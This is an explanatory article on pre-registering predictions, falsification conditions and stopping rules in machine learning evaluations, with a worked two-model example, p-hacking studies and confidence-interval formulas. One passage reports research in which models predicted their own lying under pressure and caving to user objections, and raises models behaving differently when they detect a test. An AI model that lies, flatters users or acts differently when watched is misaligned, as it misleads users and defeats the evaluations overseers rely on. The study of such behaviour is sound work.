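# Pre-registered falsification conditions and stopping rules in machine learning evaluation

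## What it means to fix a prediction before an evaluation

An evaluation study in machine learning measures what a model does, or what people do with it, to answer a stated question. The question might be whether one language model (a system that generates text) solves more chemistry problems than another, or whether programmers work faster with an assistant than without one. To pre-register a study, researchers write a time-stamped record of their predictions, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data. In it they can commit to a falsification condition, which is a result that would count as showing their prediction wrong, and to a stopping rule, which sets when data collection ends. Pre-registration began in medicine and spread through psychology after 2010. Language model researchers have taken it up more recently.

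Suppose a team predicts that model A will beat model B by at least 3 percentage points on 400 questions. Both models answer every question and each answer is right or wrong, so A must get at least 12 more questions right than B. The team chose 3 points because a smaller lead would not change anyone's choice between the models. Statisticians call such a threshold the smallest effect of interest.

### Why a score is an estimate

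Suppose A gets 292 of 400 questions right (73%) and B gets 280 (70%). These scores are exact for that run, but they give only an estimate of which model is better. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluation results, a 2-point gap between two models is often within the noise even on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) of a few thousand items. The noise is larger with only 400 questions. Some of it arises because models usually pick each word partly at random, so two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

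The claim determines what the score estimates. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates benchmark accuracy, or performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, or performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimating generalized accuracy adds uncertainty from the selection of questions. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) bases the choice on whether a repeat of the study would use the same problems. Variation between problems is sampling noise only if the problems stand in for a population of tasks. The team comparing models A and B wants to make a claim about questions of this kind, so its 400 questions are a sample,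 and another 400 would probably have given a different lead.

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to sampling. The null hypothesis is the claim under test that there is no difference, or none in the predicted direction. Here, it is that A is no better than B. The false positive rate, or Type I error rate, is how often a procedure would report a lead for A if A had none and the study were repeated many times. Researchers conventionally hold it at 5%. Power is the probability that the study detects A's lead if A really is better by a given amount, such as 3 points. Even a modest shortfall in power can make studies seem to conflict. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, calculate that if two studies of a real effect each have 80% power, both will find it at most 64% of the time.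 In about a third of cases, one study will find the effect and the other will not.

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. If the interval for A's lead over B ran from −2 to 8 points, the data would be compatible with A being slightly worse than B or a good deal better. Any single published interval either contains the true value or does not, so the 95% describes the method rather than that interval. Similarly, a 5% false positive rate does not mean that a particular positive finding has a 5% chance of being false. Training is weak protection against these misreadings. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including statisticians and methodology instructors, and found widespread errors in all groups (*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results,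 and confidence intervals*).

Many studies also report a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were correct. By convention, a p-value of 0.05 or less counts as "statistically significant". Greenland and colleagues stress the easily overlooked assumption that nobody selected the analysis because of its result.

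### Choosing after the results are in

Now suppose that A and B are equally good and that the team has registered nothing. On the first run, A gets 281 questions right and B gets 283. The team changes the prompt, the instruction text given with each question, and A gets 288 right to B's 280, a lead of 2 points. Then somebody notices that the scoring script rejects correct answers with extra words around them. Under a more lenient metric, A gains six correct answers and B gains one, so A leads by 13 questions, or 3.25 points. Alternatively, the team keeps the strict metric and excludes the 80 history questions as unrepresentative. B was 4 ahead on those, so A leads by 12 on the other 320, or 3.75 points. The team could also have declared A the winner with the first prompt by stopping after 250 questions, when A happened to be 8 ahead (3.2 points).

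The team made these decisions while looking at the lead and stopped once it was big enough. Each decision has a respectable reason, and lenient scoring may well be the better metric, but a reader who sees only the final configuration can't tell that the team arrived at it this way.

In real evaluations, the choice of set-up changes scores by far more than in this invented case. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, gave 12 models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 set-ups used in published evaluations. The set-ups varied the order of the options, the prompt format, and whether the answer came from generated text or from the probabilities the model assigned to each option. One model scored anywhere from 31% to 89%. Four of the 12 models came first under at least one set-up, although two of them did so only once, by margins of 1 and 3 questions. Large gaps between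 models are more likely to survive a change of set-up. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, rewording the prompt shifted a typical model's overall score by about 14% of the spread between the best and worst models. Models in the middle of the ranking often swapped places, while the top and bottom groups stayed apart. A change of prompt can create or erase a gap as small as the predicted 3-point lead.

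The evaluator's other choices can also change the results. When a language model does the marking, one such choice is how to word its instructions. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), paraphrasing them changed models' rank positions in 43.3% of comparisons on a question-answering task, though in none on a dialogue task. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports that, across repeated draws of 1,000-question test sets under four sampling schemes, the mix of questions could reverse which of two models scored higher. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) illustrate the effect of the metric with forecasts of how widely a social media post will spread. A model can be right almost 100% of the time when predicting whether a post will get at least 10 re-posts, but explain only about 35% of the variation when predicting the number of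 re-posts.

P-hacking is the practice of trying analyses, prompts or settings until one gives a wanted result, then reporting only that one. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) measured how much it raises the false positive rate. They simulated 15,000 experiments, each comparing two groups of 20 with no true difference between them, so a single test planned in advance would give a false positive 5% of the time. Choosing between two outcome measures, or averaging them, raised the rate to 9.5%. Adding 10 observations per group whenever the first test was not significant raised it to 7.7%. When the researcher could also choose which experimental conditions to report and whether to adjust for gender, the four freedoms together produced a false positive in 60.7% of experiments. Simmons and colleagues then used the same freedoms in a study of 20 undergraduates and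 found a statistically significant effect (p = 0.040) in which listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles made people nearly a year and a half younger, according to their birth dates.

Researchers can run and analyze a language model study in many more ways, and each attempt costs pennies. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reports 2,430 versions of one experiment, which varied the model family, the prompt, the treatment of outliers and several other choices. The experiment tested for anchoring, in which an arbitrary number shifts a later estimate toward it. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

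Researchers can p-hack in good faith. In *Psychology's Renaissance*, Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2018) write that they did so for many years, as honest researchers trying to make sense of imperfect results. The same may be true of model developers. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) finds that most of the published scores it examines for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, are above the median score that plausible prompts would give. A developer who reports the score from the prompt that worked best during development would produce that pattern without meaning to.

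Researchers fix confirmatory analyses before they see the data and choose exploratory ones afterwards. In *The Preregistration Revolution*, Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues describe confusing the two as circular reasoning, because the same data first suggest a hypothesis and then appear to support it. The error is hard to notice because people who have seen a result tend to believe they would have predicted it. Many discoveries still come from exploratory analyses, which only need to be labelled as exploratory and later tested on new data. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), a study of how small models repair faulty code, shows one way to do this. A registered set of comparisons had given a mixed result, while two unplanned comparisons in the same run looked stronger, with p-values of 0.0025 and 0.0020. The study treats these two only as leads, each of which could enter a new registered test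 once, without the old data.

### From drug trials to psychology

Medicine built the first large registries. Congress passed a law requiring trial registration in 1997, and the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, according to the site's timeline, *History, Policies, and Laws*. Medical journals then added a stronger incentive when the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its members would consider a trial for publication only if the investigators had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The main reason, according to the US National Library of Medicine in 2005, was to combat selective reporting. ClinicalTrials.gov held 13,153 trials before the policy and 22,714 one month after it took effect, according to ICMJE's *Update on Trials Registration* (2007).

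Psychologists came to the idea of fixing predictions in advance through a series of embarrassments between 2010 and 2012, which Nelson and colleagues recount. A leading journal published nine experiments supporting the claim that future events can influence people in the present, several researchers lost their jobs over fabricated data, and a famous finding about behaviour failed to replicate. In a larger check in 2015, the Open Science Collaboration repeated published psychology studies. Vaccaro reports that 97% of the original studies had significant findings, compared with 36% of the replications, and that the effects in the replications were about half the original size.

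Nelson and colleagues argue that p-hacking also explains why nearly all published psychology experiments succeeded even though most experiments were too small to have much power. They think it more likely that researchers discarded failed analyses than that they left whole studies in the file drawer, which was the usual explanation. They calculate that getting four significant results for a false prediction would take about 160 studies without p-hacking and about 13 with it.

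Free online services made registration easy. The Open Science Framework (OSF) opened in 2012, and AsPredicted, a form with eight short questions, followed in December 2015. A registered report is stricter: reviewers assess the question and the plan, and the journal accepts the paper before the results exist, so it can't reject the paper for a disappointing outcome. Ordinary pre-registration doesn't require anyone to review the plan, and researchers can still leave a failed study unpublished. Nosek and colleagues, who favour pre-registration, conceded that the evidence for its effect on reproducibility was then mostly correlational.

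### The parts of a registration

Forms differ in layout, but a registration for an evaluation study needs seven parts. For models A and B they might read as follows.

| Part | What it settles | The A-against-B study |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The expected result, with direction and size | A beats B by at least 3 percentage points |
| Measure | How an output becomes a score | Share of answers that match the key under a named scoring script |
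| Sample | Which items, and how many | 400 questions drawn at random from a named pool |
| Exclusions | Which outputs or items drop out, and why | None; a refusal or unreadable answer counts as wrong |
| Analysis | The calculation that decides | Question-by-question comparison, with a 95% confidence interval for A's lead |
| Falsification condition | The result that counts against the prediction | The whole interval lies below 3 points |
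| Stopping rule | When data collection ends | When both models have answered all 400 questions; nobody computes the lead earlier |

Preregistrations for language model evaluations need extra detail under several of these headings. In Vaccaro's template, researchers report the exact model version, the verbatim prompt and the settings that control randomness. They also report how many prompts they tried beforehand, since a team could otherwise try many and register only the one that worked best. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, adapt the AsPredicted form and ask for a rule for invalid outputs, such as rerunning the item once with identical settings before dropping it. The exclusions row matters because A's percentage goes up if A refuses 15 hard questions and the team leaves them out.

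When a plan is registered matters as much as what it says. Lytsy and colleagues wrote a plan at the start of their review and first searched the literature in December 2021, but they didn't post the plan publicly until May 2025. They rightly say that they did not register it prospectively. Studies also don't always go as planned. Nosek and colleagues imagine a researcher who registers a study of 100 infants but can recruit only 60, some of whom fall asleep. She can report what she changed and why, and readers can judge how much the changes weaken the study by comparing it with the original plan. Such comparisons can also reveal omissions. In one sample of registered studies that Nosek and colleagues cite, 40% of the published papers left out at least one experimental condition and 70% left out at least one outcome measure.

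Simmons and colleagues proposed six requirements for authors, the first of which is to fix the stopping rule before data collection begins and report it. The rule may be arbitrary. They accept "as many observations as we could before the end of the semester" because the results cannot influence it. A study's stopping rule determines how many questions, runs or participants go into a measurement, and it applies even when the models finished training long ago. It differs from early stopping in machine learning, where engineers halt a model's training when performance on held-out data no longer improves. They deliberately use the results to decide when to stop, because the aim is a better model.

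## Writing a condition that can fail, and reading the failure

Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must rule out some observation that could, in principle, occur. The more outcomes a claim permits, the less informative it is and the less severely it can be tested. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper’s philosophy*, notes that Popper also wanted investigators to agree beforehand on what would count as a refutation, though Popper treated any such agreement as provisional.

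The claim "Model A reasons better than model B" rules out almost no results. If A gets fewer answers right, a defender can say its explanations are clearer, so the team has to fix a measure, such as the share of answers that match the key. If A loses on school algebra, a defender can say reasoning only shows in longer problems, so the team has to name the population of questions. The team also has to commit to a direction and a minimum size for the difference, because otherwise a lead of one question in 400 would count as support. Finally, it has to set a threshold for reaching a verdict from the measured lead and its uncertainty.

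Making a claim testable usually makes it narrower. Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, predicted that longer reasoning makes language models answer worse when nobody can know the answer, such as which two powers will sign the first binding AI safety treaty. The registration called for three experts to rate the answers' coherence. The study instead gave a model a point for choosing "cannot be determined", which a script can check. This is cheaper and more objective, but it measures whether models identify a question as unanswerable, which they can do even when they reason badly.

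### Supported, refuted or inconclusive

A complete rule covers every possible result. The team comparing A and B chose 3 points as its smallest effect of interest. The data support the prediction if the whole 95% confidence interval for A's lead lies above 3 points, and refute it if the whole interval lies below 3. Otherwise the study is inconclusive.

| 95% interval for A's lead, in points | Significantly different from zero? | Verdict on a lead of at least 3 points |
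|---|---|---|
| 4 to 8 | Yes | Supported |
| −2 to 2 | No | Refuted |
| 1 to 7 | Yes | Inconclusive |
| 0.5 to 2.5 | Yes | Refuted |
| −2 to 8 | No | Inconclusive |

Statistical significance is a poor guide to the verdict. An interval of 1 to 7 points is evidence that A is better than B, and many papers would report it as a success. But the data are also consistent with a true lead of 1.5 points, which the team said in advance would change nobody's choice.

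Under this rule, support and refutation are equally hard to get with 400 questions. The interval will seldom be narrower than about 3 points either side of the measured lead, so A's measured lead has to exceed 6 points for the result to be "supported". If A's true lead is exactly 6, that will happen only about half the time. For refutation, the measured lead has to fall below zero, so if the two models are equally good, the study will still be inconclusive about half the time. A team that wants intervals as narrow as 4 to 8 or −2 to 2 generally needs more questions.

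### Showing that a difference is negligible

Papers often describe both of the non-significant results in the table as "no difference". That is a fair summary of the interval from −2 to 2, but with an interval from −2 to 8, the study was too small to tell.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by taking as its null hypothesis that the models differ by at least some margin, here 3 points in either direction. In the usual procedure, two one-sided tests, the analyst checks whether the data reject both a lead of 3 or more for A and a lead of 3 or more for B. If they do, the analyst concludes that the difference is smaller than the margin. This amounts to checking that the whole interval fits between −3 and 3. Convention allows a 90% interval, so using the 95% interval is stricter. The interval of 0.5 to 2.5 also passes, because A is better by an amount too small to matter. An interval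 of −9 to −4 would refute the team's prediction without showing equivalence, since B would be well ahead.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, pre-registered the wording they would use for each kind of interval. They asked language models to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would lie under pressure or abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and correlated the predictions with the measured behaviour. Their margin was a correlation of 0.05, one fifth of what their strongest method of asking had achieved on development data. They would write "equivalence" only if the whole interval lay within the margin. If only its upper end lay below the margin, they would say that any advantage was too small to matter. If the interval straddled zero and reached or passed the margin, they would call the result only a null.

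The researchers had expected to rule out a meaningful advantage for the largest models over smaller ones. The measured advantage was only 0.02, but the interval ran from −0.12 to 0.17, which was too wide to rule one out, so they reported a null result and counted their claim as weakened. Without the registered wording, they could easily have written that scale makes no difference.

In Bogdan's plan, a small effect can also count against a theory that predicts a large one. The theory was that instructions to reason step by step would reduce accuracy on unanswerable questions, and by more than on ordinary ones. It would be confirmed if a Bayesian model gave a probability above 95% that the effect ran in the predicted direction and the median estimated drop was more than 6 points. It would fail if the probability of the opposite direction exceeded 95%. It would also fail if the direction was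 right but the drop was under 3 points, because the theory predicts a drop large enough to affect decisions. A drop of 3 to 6 points, or an uncertain direction, would be inconclusive.

This rule is better than most because the theory still counts as refuted if the effect is so small that only a huge sample could detect it. The rule has two weaknesses. First, it judges size by the median estimate and ignores the rest of the interval. A median drop of 2.9 points with an interval from 0 to 6 would count as a refutation, even though the data would be compatible with a drop twice as large. Second, Bogdan chose the 6-point floor by comparing floors of 6, 8 and 10 points and taking the most powerful one that produced no false confirmations under the null hypothesis. That shows what the study could detect, but not how large a drop would matter to someone using the model, which is the basis the A-against-B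 team used to choose its 3 points.

### Requiring every criterion to pass

Bogdan's plan requires both a direction and a size for confirmation. A registration could also list five or ten criteria and require all of them to pass, which gives strong protection against false success. If A has no advantage on one of the criteria, that criterion will pass at most 5% of the time, so the whole list can't pass more often than that. If passing any one of ten independent criteria were enough, there would be a false success 40% of the time when A had no advantage on any of them.

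Requiring A to pass every criterion reduces the study's power. If A really is better on five independent criteria and the study has 80% power for each, A will pass all five only 33% of the time. With ten criteria, the figure is 11%. To keep 80% power overall with five criteria, the study would need about 96% power for each. Criteria scored on the same answers tend to pass or fail together, so the loss is usually smaller than this, but it can still be large.

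If a theory must meet every criterion on a long list, failing is weak evidence against it, because a true theory might fail two times in three. A team should state separately which results would refute the theory, as Bogdan did, or name one criterion as primary. Blandfort and Pawar judged each of their 13 registered claims separately and found that nine held, one held partly and three did not. An all-or-nothing rule would have recorded the whole set as a failure and hidden that their central claim had held.

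### What a failed prediction refutes

If the interval for A's lead is −2 to 2, the prediction of a 3-point lead has failed, but "A reasons better" might still be true. The team derived its prediction from that claim together with several assumptions: that the prompt suits both models equally, that the scoring script marks correct answers as correct, that the answer key is right, and that the questions test reasoning rather than memory. If the hypothesis H and the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ jointly imply the prediction, and the prediction is false, then at least one of H, A₁, …, Aₙ is false, but the failure alone doesn't show which.

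Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem, after Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine. As Choi puts it in *Preregistration and Predictivism*, Duhem's thesis is that a theory always needs background assumptions before it entails any evidence. Evaluations of language models rely on many such assumptions. Elicitation, the way researchers get a model to show what it can do, may be poor. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activity, may find nothing because the model doesn't represent the property or because the probe is too weak to detect it.

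Validity checks help narrow down why a prediction failed. A validity check is a test, fixed in advance, of whether the apparatus worked, and the team judges it separately from the prediction. One kind is a positive control, in which the team feeds in something that a working apparatus must detect. The A-against-B team could mark 50 answers by hand and require the script's marks to match on at least 49. It could also include a third model that it knows to be 15 points worse than B, since a study that misses a 15-point gap cannot judge a 3-point one. Researchers using a probe can plant a known property in a model and check whether the probe detects it.

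If a check fails, the study is void, whether A came out ahead or behind. The team should determine whether the checks passed before anyone computes A's lead. Otherwise it will look hard for faults in the scoring script only when A loses.

Other controls should show no effect. Bogdan used the same prompts for 14 arithmetic and probability questions as for the unanswerable ones. If longer reasoning had also reduced accuracy on these, the likely cause would have been the prompts rather than something specific to unanswerable questions.

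Controls rest on assumptions too, as Bogdan's pilot shows. Every model was supposed to get one control question, 47 × 83, right, but the small model in the pilot did so in only 1 of 15 attempts, so Bogdan switched to easier products. A more important check tested a score for a model's uncertainty, based largely on how much its answers varied between runs. The score should have been higher for unanswerable questions than for ordinary ones, but it was slightly lower (0.37 against 0.40), partly because the model kept correctly answering "cannot be determined", which produced no variation.

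Bogdan amended the check, and the main study then classified questions by type instead of by score, a departure disclosed in the paper. The classification wasn't arbitrary, since the questions had passed other screens, including one for disagreement between models. But the theory is about a model's uncertainty over its own evidence, and without a working measure of that uncertainty, the study tests the theory less directly than planned in the registration.

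A list of possible failure points makes this kind of reasoning more systematic, and Blandfort and Pawar provide an unusually full one. When they gave models only a description of a situation, the models' predictions of their own behaviour correlated with that behaviour at just 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Poor self-knowledge is one possible explanation among several. Blandfort and Pawar trace one chain from the researcher's intention to the model's answer and the resulting prediction, and another from the model's dispositions to its scored behaviour, and an error has to enter at one of eight links.

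| Link | What might go wrong | Check and result |
|---|---|---|
| Shared assumptions | Training a model to predict itself changes its behaviour | They measured behaviour again after training; it had shifted |
| Question | The wording leaves out something important | They showed models the exact test items; the correlation rose only to 0.24 |
| Interpretation | The model takes the question in another sense | The exact items also address this; repeated answers were highly consistent |
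| Self-knowledge | The model has only a general picture of AI assistants | Answers fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as the model's own (0.25 against 0.27) |
| Report | The model hides or garbles what it knows | A format that let models avoid admitting to any single behaviour gave a correlation of 0.00 |
| Conversion | Researchers turn answers into predictions badly | They froze every setting before scoring the test data |
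| Behaviour | The model acts differently because it detects a test | No check |
| Scoring | The measured rates are mostly noise | They dropped results with reliability below 0.5 |

On tests with a single question and answer, the checks leave self-knowledge and reporting as the main possible sources of error. On tests with long interactions, the models saw only the opening situation, so their poor predictions might reflect the difficulty of forecasting a long exchange. Nothing rules out that models recognised the tests. Blandfort and Pawar claim only that their list covers every place where an error can enter, and many mechanisms could operate at each. They offer the list to answer objections reviewers might raise. It would be more useful if a team fixed it, with a check for each entry, before seeing any results, because the team would then have less freedom to pick a convenient explanation.

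### When a rescue is legitimate

Sometimes a prediction fails because an auxiliary assumption is false. Choi recounts two cases from the philosopher John Worrall. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted. John Adams kept the theory and dropped the assumption that no other planet was disturbing Uranus. This implied an undiscovered planet, and Gottfried Galle then saw Neptune through a telescope. Philip Gosse, by contrast, defended the belief that the Earth is only thousands of years old by proposing that God had created fossils that looked ancient. His proposal fits the fossils perfectly, but it gives people who don't already believe in a young Earth no reason to do so, and it predicts nothing that anyone could check.

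Imre Lakatos made much the same distinction. He called a research programme progressive if its repairs predict new facts and some of those predictions are confirmed, and degenerating if its repairs only accommodate known failures.

A defender of the claim that model A beats model B who blames the prompt for a failure should be able to say what kind of prompt would be fair. The defender can then register a 3-point lead under such a prompt and test it on 400 new questions. The first result stays on the record as a failure under the first prompt. If the second study also fails and the defender blames the questions, the claim is getting narrower and closer to circular, since it covers only the questions on which A does better. The report should also give the number of attempts, because with enough revised tests, one will eventually succeed by chance.

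### Why the condition should come first

The practical reason for stating a condition in advance is that it makes an unfavorable result harder to excuse. Philosophers disagree about whether it also makes the evidence stronger.

The main argument for pre-registration comes from Deborah Mayo's account of severity. A claim passes a severe test if it would very probably have failed the test had it been false. Severity depends on the whole procedure, including any unpublished parts. Rubin describes a researcher who plans three tests, each with a 5% false positive rate, and reports only the significant one. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, so the minimum severity falls from 0.95 to 0.86. The psychologist Daniël Lakens therefore argues that the point of pre-registration is to let other people judge how severe a test was. In Rubin's example, the plan would show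 them the two unreported tests.

Rubin accepts this for Mayo's kind of severity but argues that it doesn't apply to Popper's. Popper measured severity as p(e | h, b) / p(e | b), the probability of the evidence e given the hypothesis h and background knowledge b, divided by its probability given b alone. The formula doesn't include the researcher's motives or discarded analyses. Popper also required tests to be "sincere", meaning that the evidence should be improbable on background knowledge, well below one half, and that an accepted rival theory should predict something different. Rubin argues that other scientists can judge all of this from the published report, so a registration adds nothing.

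The argument depends on what counts as the evidence. Suppose that background knowledge gives A a 20% chance of a clear lead under any one prompt, and that the hypothesis raises this to 80%. The ratio of these probabilities is 4. Now suppose the team tried five prompts and reported the best. Rubin would limit the inference to the one reported test, which leaves the ratio at 4. But if the evidence is that at least one of five prompts put A ahead, and the five attempts were independent, background knowledge alone makes it 67% likely. The ratio drops to about 1.5, and the test no longer meets Popper's requirement of improbable evidence. Readers can't choose between these descriptions unless they know how many prompts the team tried. Rubin's fallback is that critics with different biases will expose a weak result in time. They may, but a registration lets them do it much faster.

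Rubin's second objection applies to Mayo's severity too. Advocates of pre-registration describe it as "a plan, not a prison". In the surveys Rubin collects from psychology, neuroscience, clinical trials and other fields, about three-quarters of registered studies deviated from their plans at least once. A researcher might plan one statistical test and switch to another because the data violate an assumption of the first. Different samples would call for different switches, so nobody can count the tests the procedure might involve, and Rubin concludes that its false positive rate rises by an unknown amount.

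This goes too far, because the formula behind the 14% gives the chance that at least one of several independent tests comes out positive, while a researcher who switches tests still draws only one conclusion from each sample. The false positive rate stays at 5% if the reason for switching is unrelated to the result and each test is valid where the researcher uses it. It rises only to the extent that the choice depends on the result. Registration can't prevent that dependence, but it shows readers where to look for it. Rubin also grants that pre-registration works when the procedure is truly fixed, as in industrial quality control. A team evaluating language models can get closer to a fixed procedure than most psychologists, because it can write the analysis as code, try it on practice data and then run it unchanged.

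Choi's defence of pre-registration starts from predictivism, the view that successful predictions are better evidence than explanations fitted to known data. Timing alone can't be what matters, because astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, and it still counted strongly in favour of general relativity, since he hadn't used it to build the theory. Many predictivists therefore hold that a successful prediction is valuable as a sign of something else, such as a reliable method. Patrick Maher imagines Peter, who correctly predicts 99 random-looking coin flips, and Adel, who watches the flips and then lists them. Both then predict that the hundredth flip will be heads. Peter evidently has a reliable method, so we should trust him, but Adel's list is no evidence about the hundredth flip.

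On this view, a registry is useful because it preserves failed predictions as well as successful ones, so readers can judge how reliable a researcher's methods are. Registration also helps answer Finnur Dellsén's opposing argument that researchers who have staked a prediction have a motive to massage the data, unlike those who only want to explain it. A registered sampling plan and analysis limit the opportunity to do so.

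The weak point of pre-registration is the assumption that the prediction came before the data. Choi acknowledges that researchers can register a study after they know its results. A psychologist would have to recruit participants in secret to do this, but anyone with access to a language model can run the experiment in an afternoon and then register the hypothesis that worked. The time-stamp proves that the prediction came first only if the model or the test questions did not yet exist when the team registered.

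## Confidence intervals and the size of sampling error

The verdict on models A and B depends on where the confidence interval for A's lead falls. Suppose both models have now answered all 400 questions. A got 312 right (78%) and B got 296 (74%), so A leads by 4 points. The team needs to know how far this measured lead might be from the true lead.

### From a score to an interval

Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a model has probability p of answering a randomly drawn question correctly, its average score is p. A right answer lies 1 − p above that average and a wrong one lies p below it. The variance, or average squared distance from the mean, is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

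SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Since p is unknown, the analyst uses the observed score instead. For A, this gives a standard error of √(0.78 × 0.22 / 400) = 0.0207, or about 2.1 percentage points.

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores approximately follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), even when each score is only zero or one. A normal variable falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, so the 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The intervals are 73.9% to 82.1% for A and 69.7% to 78.3% for B.

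*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives these formulas for language model evaluations. It also covers partial credit, where the analyst replaces p(1 − p) with the sample variance of the scores.

The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions. The variance p(1 − p) is largest at 50%, so the margin for a single model on a 400-question test is at most 4.9 points either way.

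### What each kind of repetition can reduce

A score can vary because of the questions, the model's answers, the training run or the grader. Repeating one part of a study reduces only some of this variation.

| Source of variation | What reduces it | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Which questions the team drew | More questions | Running the same questions again |
| Which answer the model gave to a question | Several answers per question, or more questions | Grading the same answers again |
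| The random seed used in training | Retraining with new seeds | More questions or answers for one trained model |
| Random grading errors | Grading each answer several times, or more questions | Retraining the model |
| A grader's systematic bias | Checking a random subset against human marks | More questions, answers or seeds |

The first two rows have a simple formula. Let x be a model's average score on one question over endless attempts, and let σ² be the variance of single answers around that average. If the model answers each of n questions K times, the variance of its overall score is

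(Var(x) + E[σ²] / K) / n

where E[σ²] is the average of σ² across questions. More questions shrink both terms, while more answers per question shrink only the second. In an example of Miller's, x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes Var(x) 1/12 and E[σ²] 1/6. Asking each question twice then cuts the total variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. On multiple-choice questions that need no written reasoning, the analyst can use the probability the model assigns to the right option as its score, which removes the second term entirely.

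Some evaluators instead lower the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, until the model always gives the same answer to a question. Miller advises against this. In the same example, the model now always answers a question correctly if it used to be right 60% of the time, and always incorrectly if it used to be right 40% of the time. The variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. That equals the total variance of one answer per question at the normal temperature, so the team has gained no precision and can no longer gain any by averaging several answers to each question. The score may also change. If x is spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the average rises from 67% to 75%.

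Repeated runs on the same questions can make a result look more certain than it is. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines two models that never change their answers and get 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions right. Repeated runs would show no variation, yet another 100 questions would typically shift either score by about 5 points. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, covers three runs of each model on each benchmark, and almost 90% of the results varied by less than 1 point. The least stable benchmark had 100 questions and an average standard deviation of 3.1 points. By the formula above, the full standard error on 100 questions is 4 to 5 points for any score between 20% and 80%. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that interpret images and video, reports standard deviations below 0.5 points over three runs and rightly warns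 against using them to judge whether two models differ.

Training seeds matter when researchers claim that one training recipe beats another, because the same recipe gives a different model with each seed. The A-against-B team can ignore them because it is comparing two finished models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained a model with only the seed changed to see how much the scores moved. The training variance was about twice the variance that researchers can estimate from one run per recipe.

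Three seeds is a common choice and better than one, but it gives a poor estimate of the spread between seeds. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) reports that with three seeds, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.52 to 6.3 times the observed one. The study calculates one interval for the choice of test items and another for the choice of seeds, and does not interpret differences that neither interval resolves. A claim about a training recipe should rest on a difference that both intervals resolve, since one resolved only by the item interval might vanish on retraining.

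Grading errors are harder to deal with when they favour one model. If a grader overrates A and B equally, the error cancels out of the difference. If it overrates long answers and A writes longer ones, A gets a false lead, and a larger sample only narrows the interval around the wrong number. High agreement with human markers is weak evidence that a grader is free of such bias. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated language model graders with various biases. For several common measures of agreement on five-point ratings, the false positive rate was highest when agreement was 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers conventionally call "almost perfect". It returned to normal only above 0.99. A likely reason is that when a grader's scores contain less random noise, its bias is more likely to produce a statistically significant difference between the models.

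Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference. People mark a random subset of the answers, and the analyst uses the automated grader's errors on that subset to correct its scores on the whole set. The confidence interval includes the uncertainty of the correction. If the grader's squared correlation with human marks is 0.4, each human mark is as informative as about 1.5 human marks would be without the grader. Arawjo considers a grader too poor to use if its squared correlation is below 0.2.

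### Comparing two models on the same questions

A and B answered the same questions, and a paired comparison takes this into account. If they had answered different questions, their standard errors would combine as √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 3.0 points. A's lead would then be 4 points plus or minus 5.9, an interval from −1.9 to 9.9.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 284 | 28 |
| A wrong | 12 | 76 |

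Subtracting B's score from A's on each question gives 1 on 28 questions, −1 on 12 and 0 on the other 360. The mean difference is 16/400, or 4 points as before. The variance is the average squared difference minus the squared mean, (28 + 12)/400 − 0.04² = 0.0984. The standard error is √(0.0984 / 400), or 1.57 points, so the lead is 4 points plus or minus 3.1, and the interval now runs from 0.9 to 7.1.

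Pairing helps because some questions are hard for both models. An unlucky draw of hard questions lowers both scores and leaves the difference much as it was. Miller writes the gain in terms of r, the correlation between the two models' question scores:

SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

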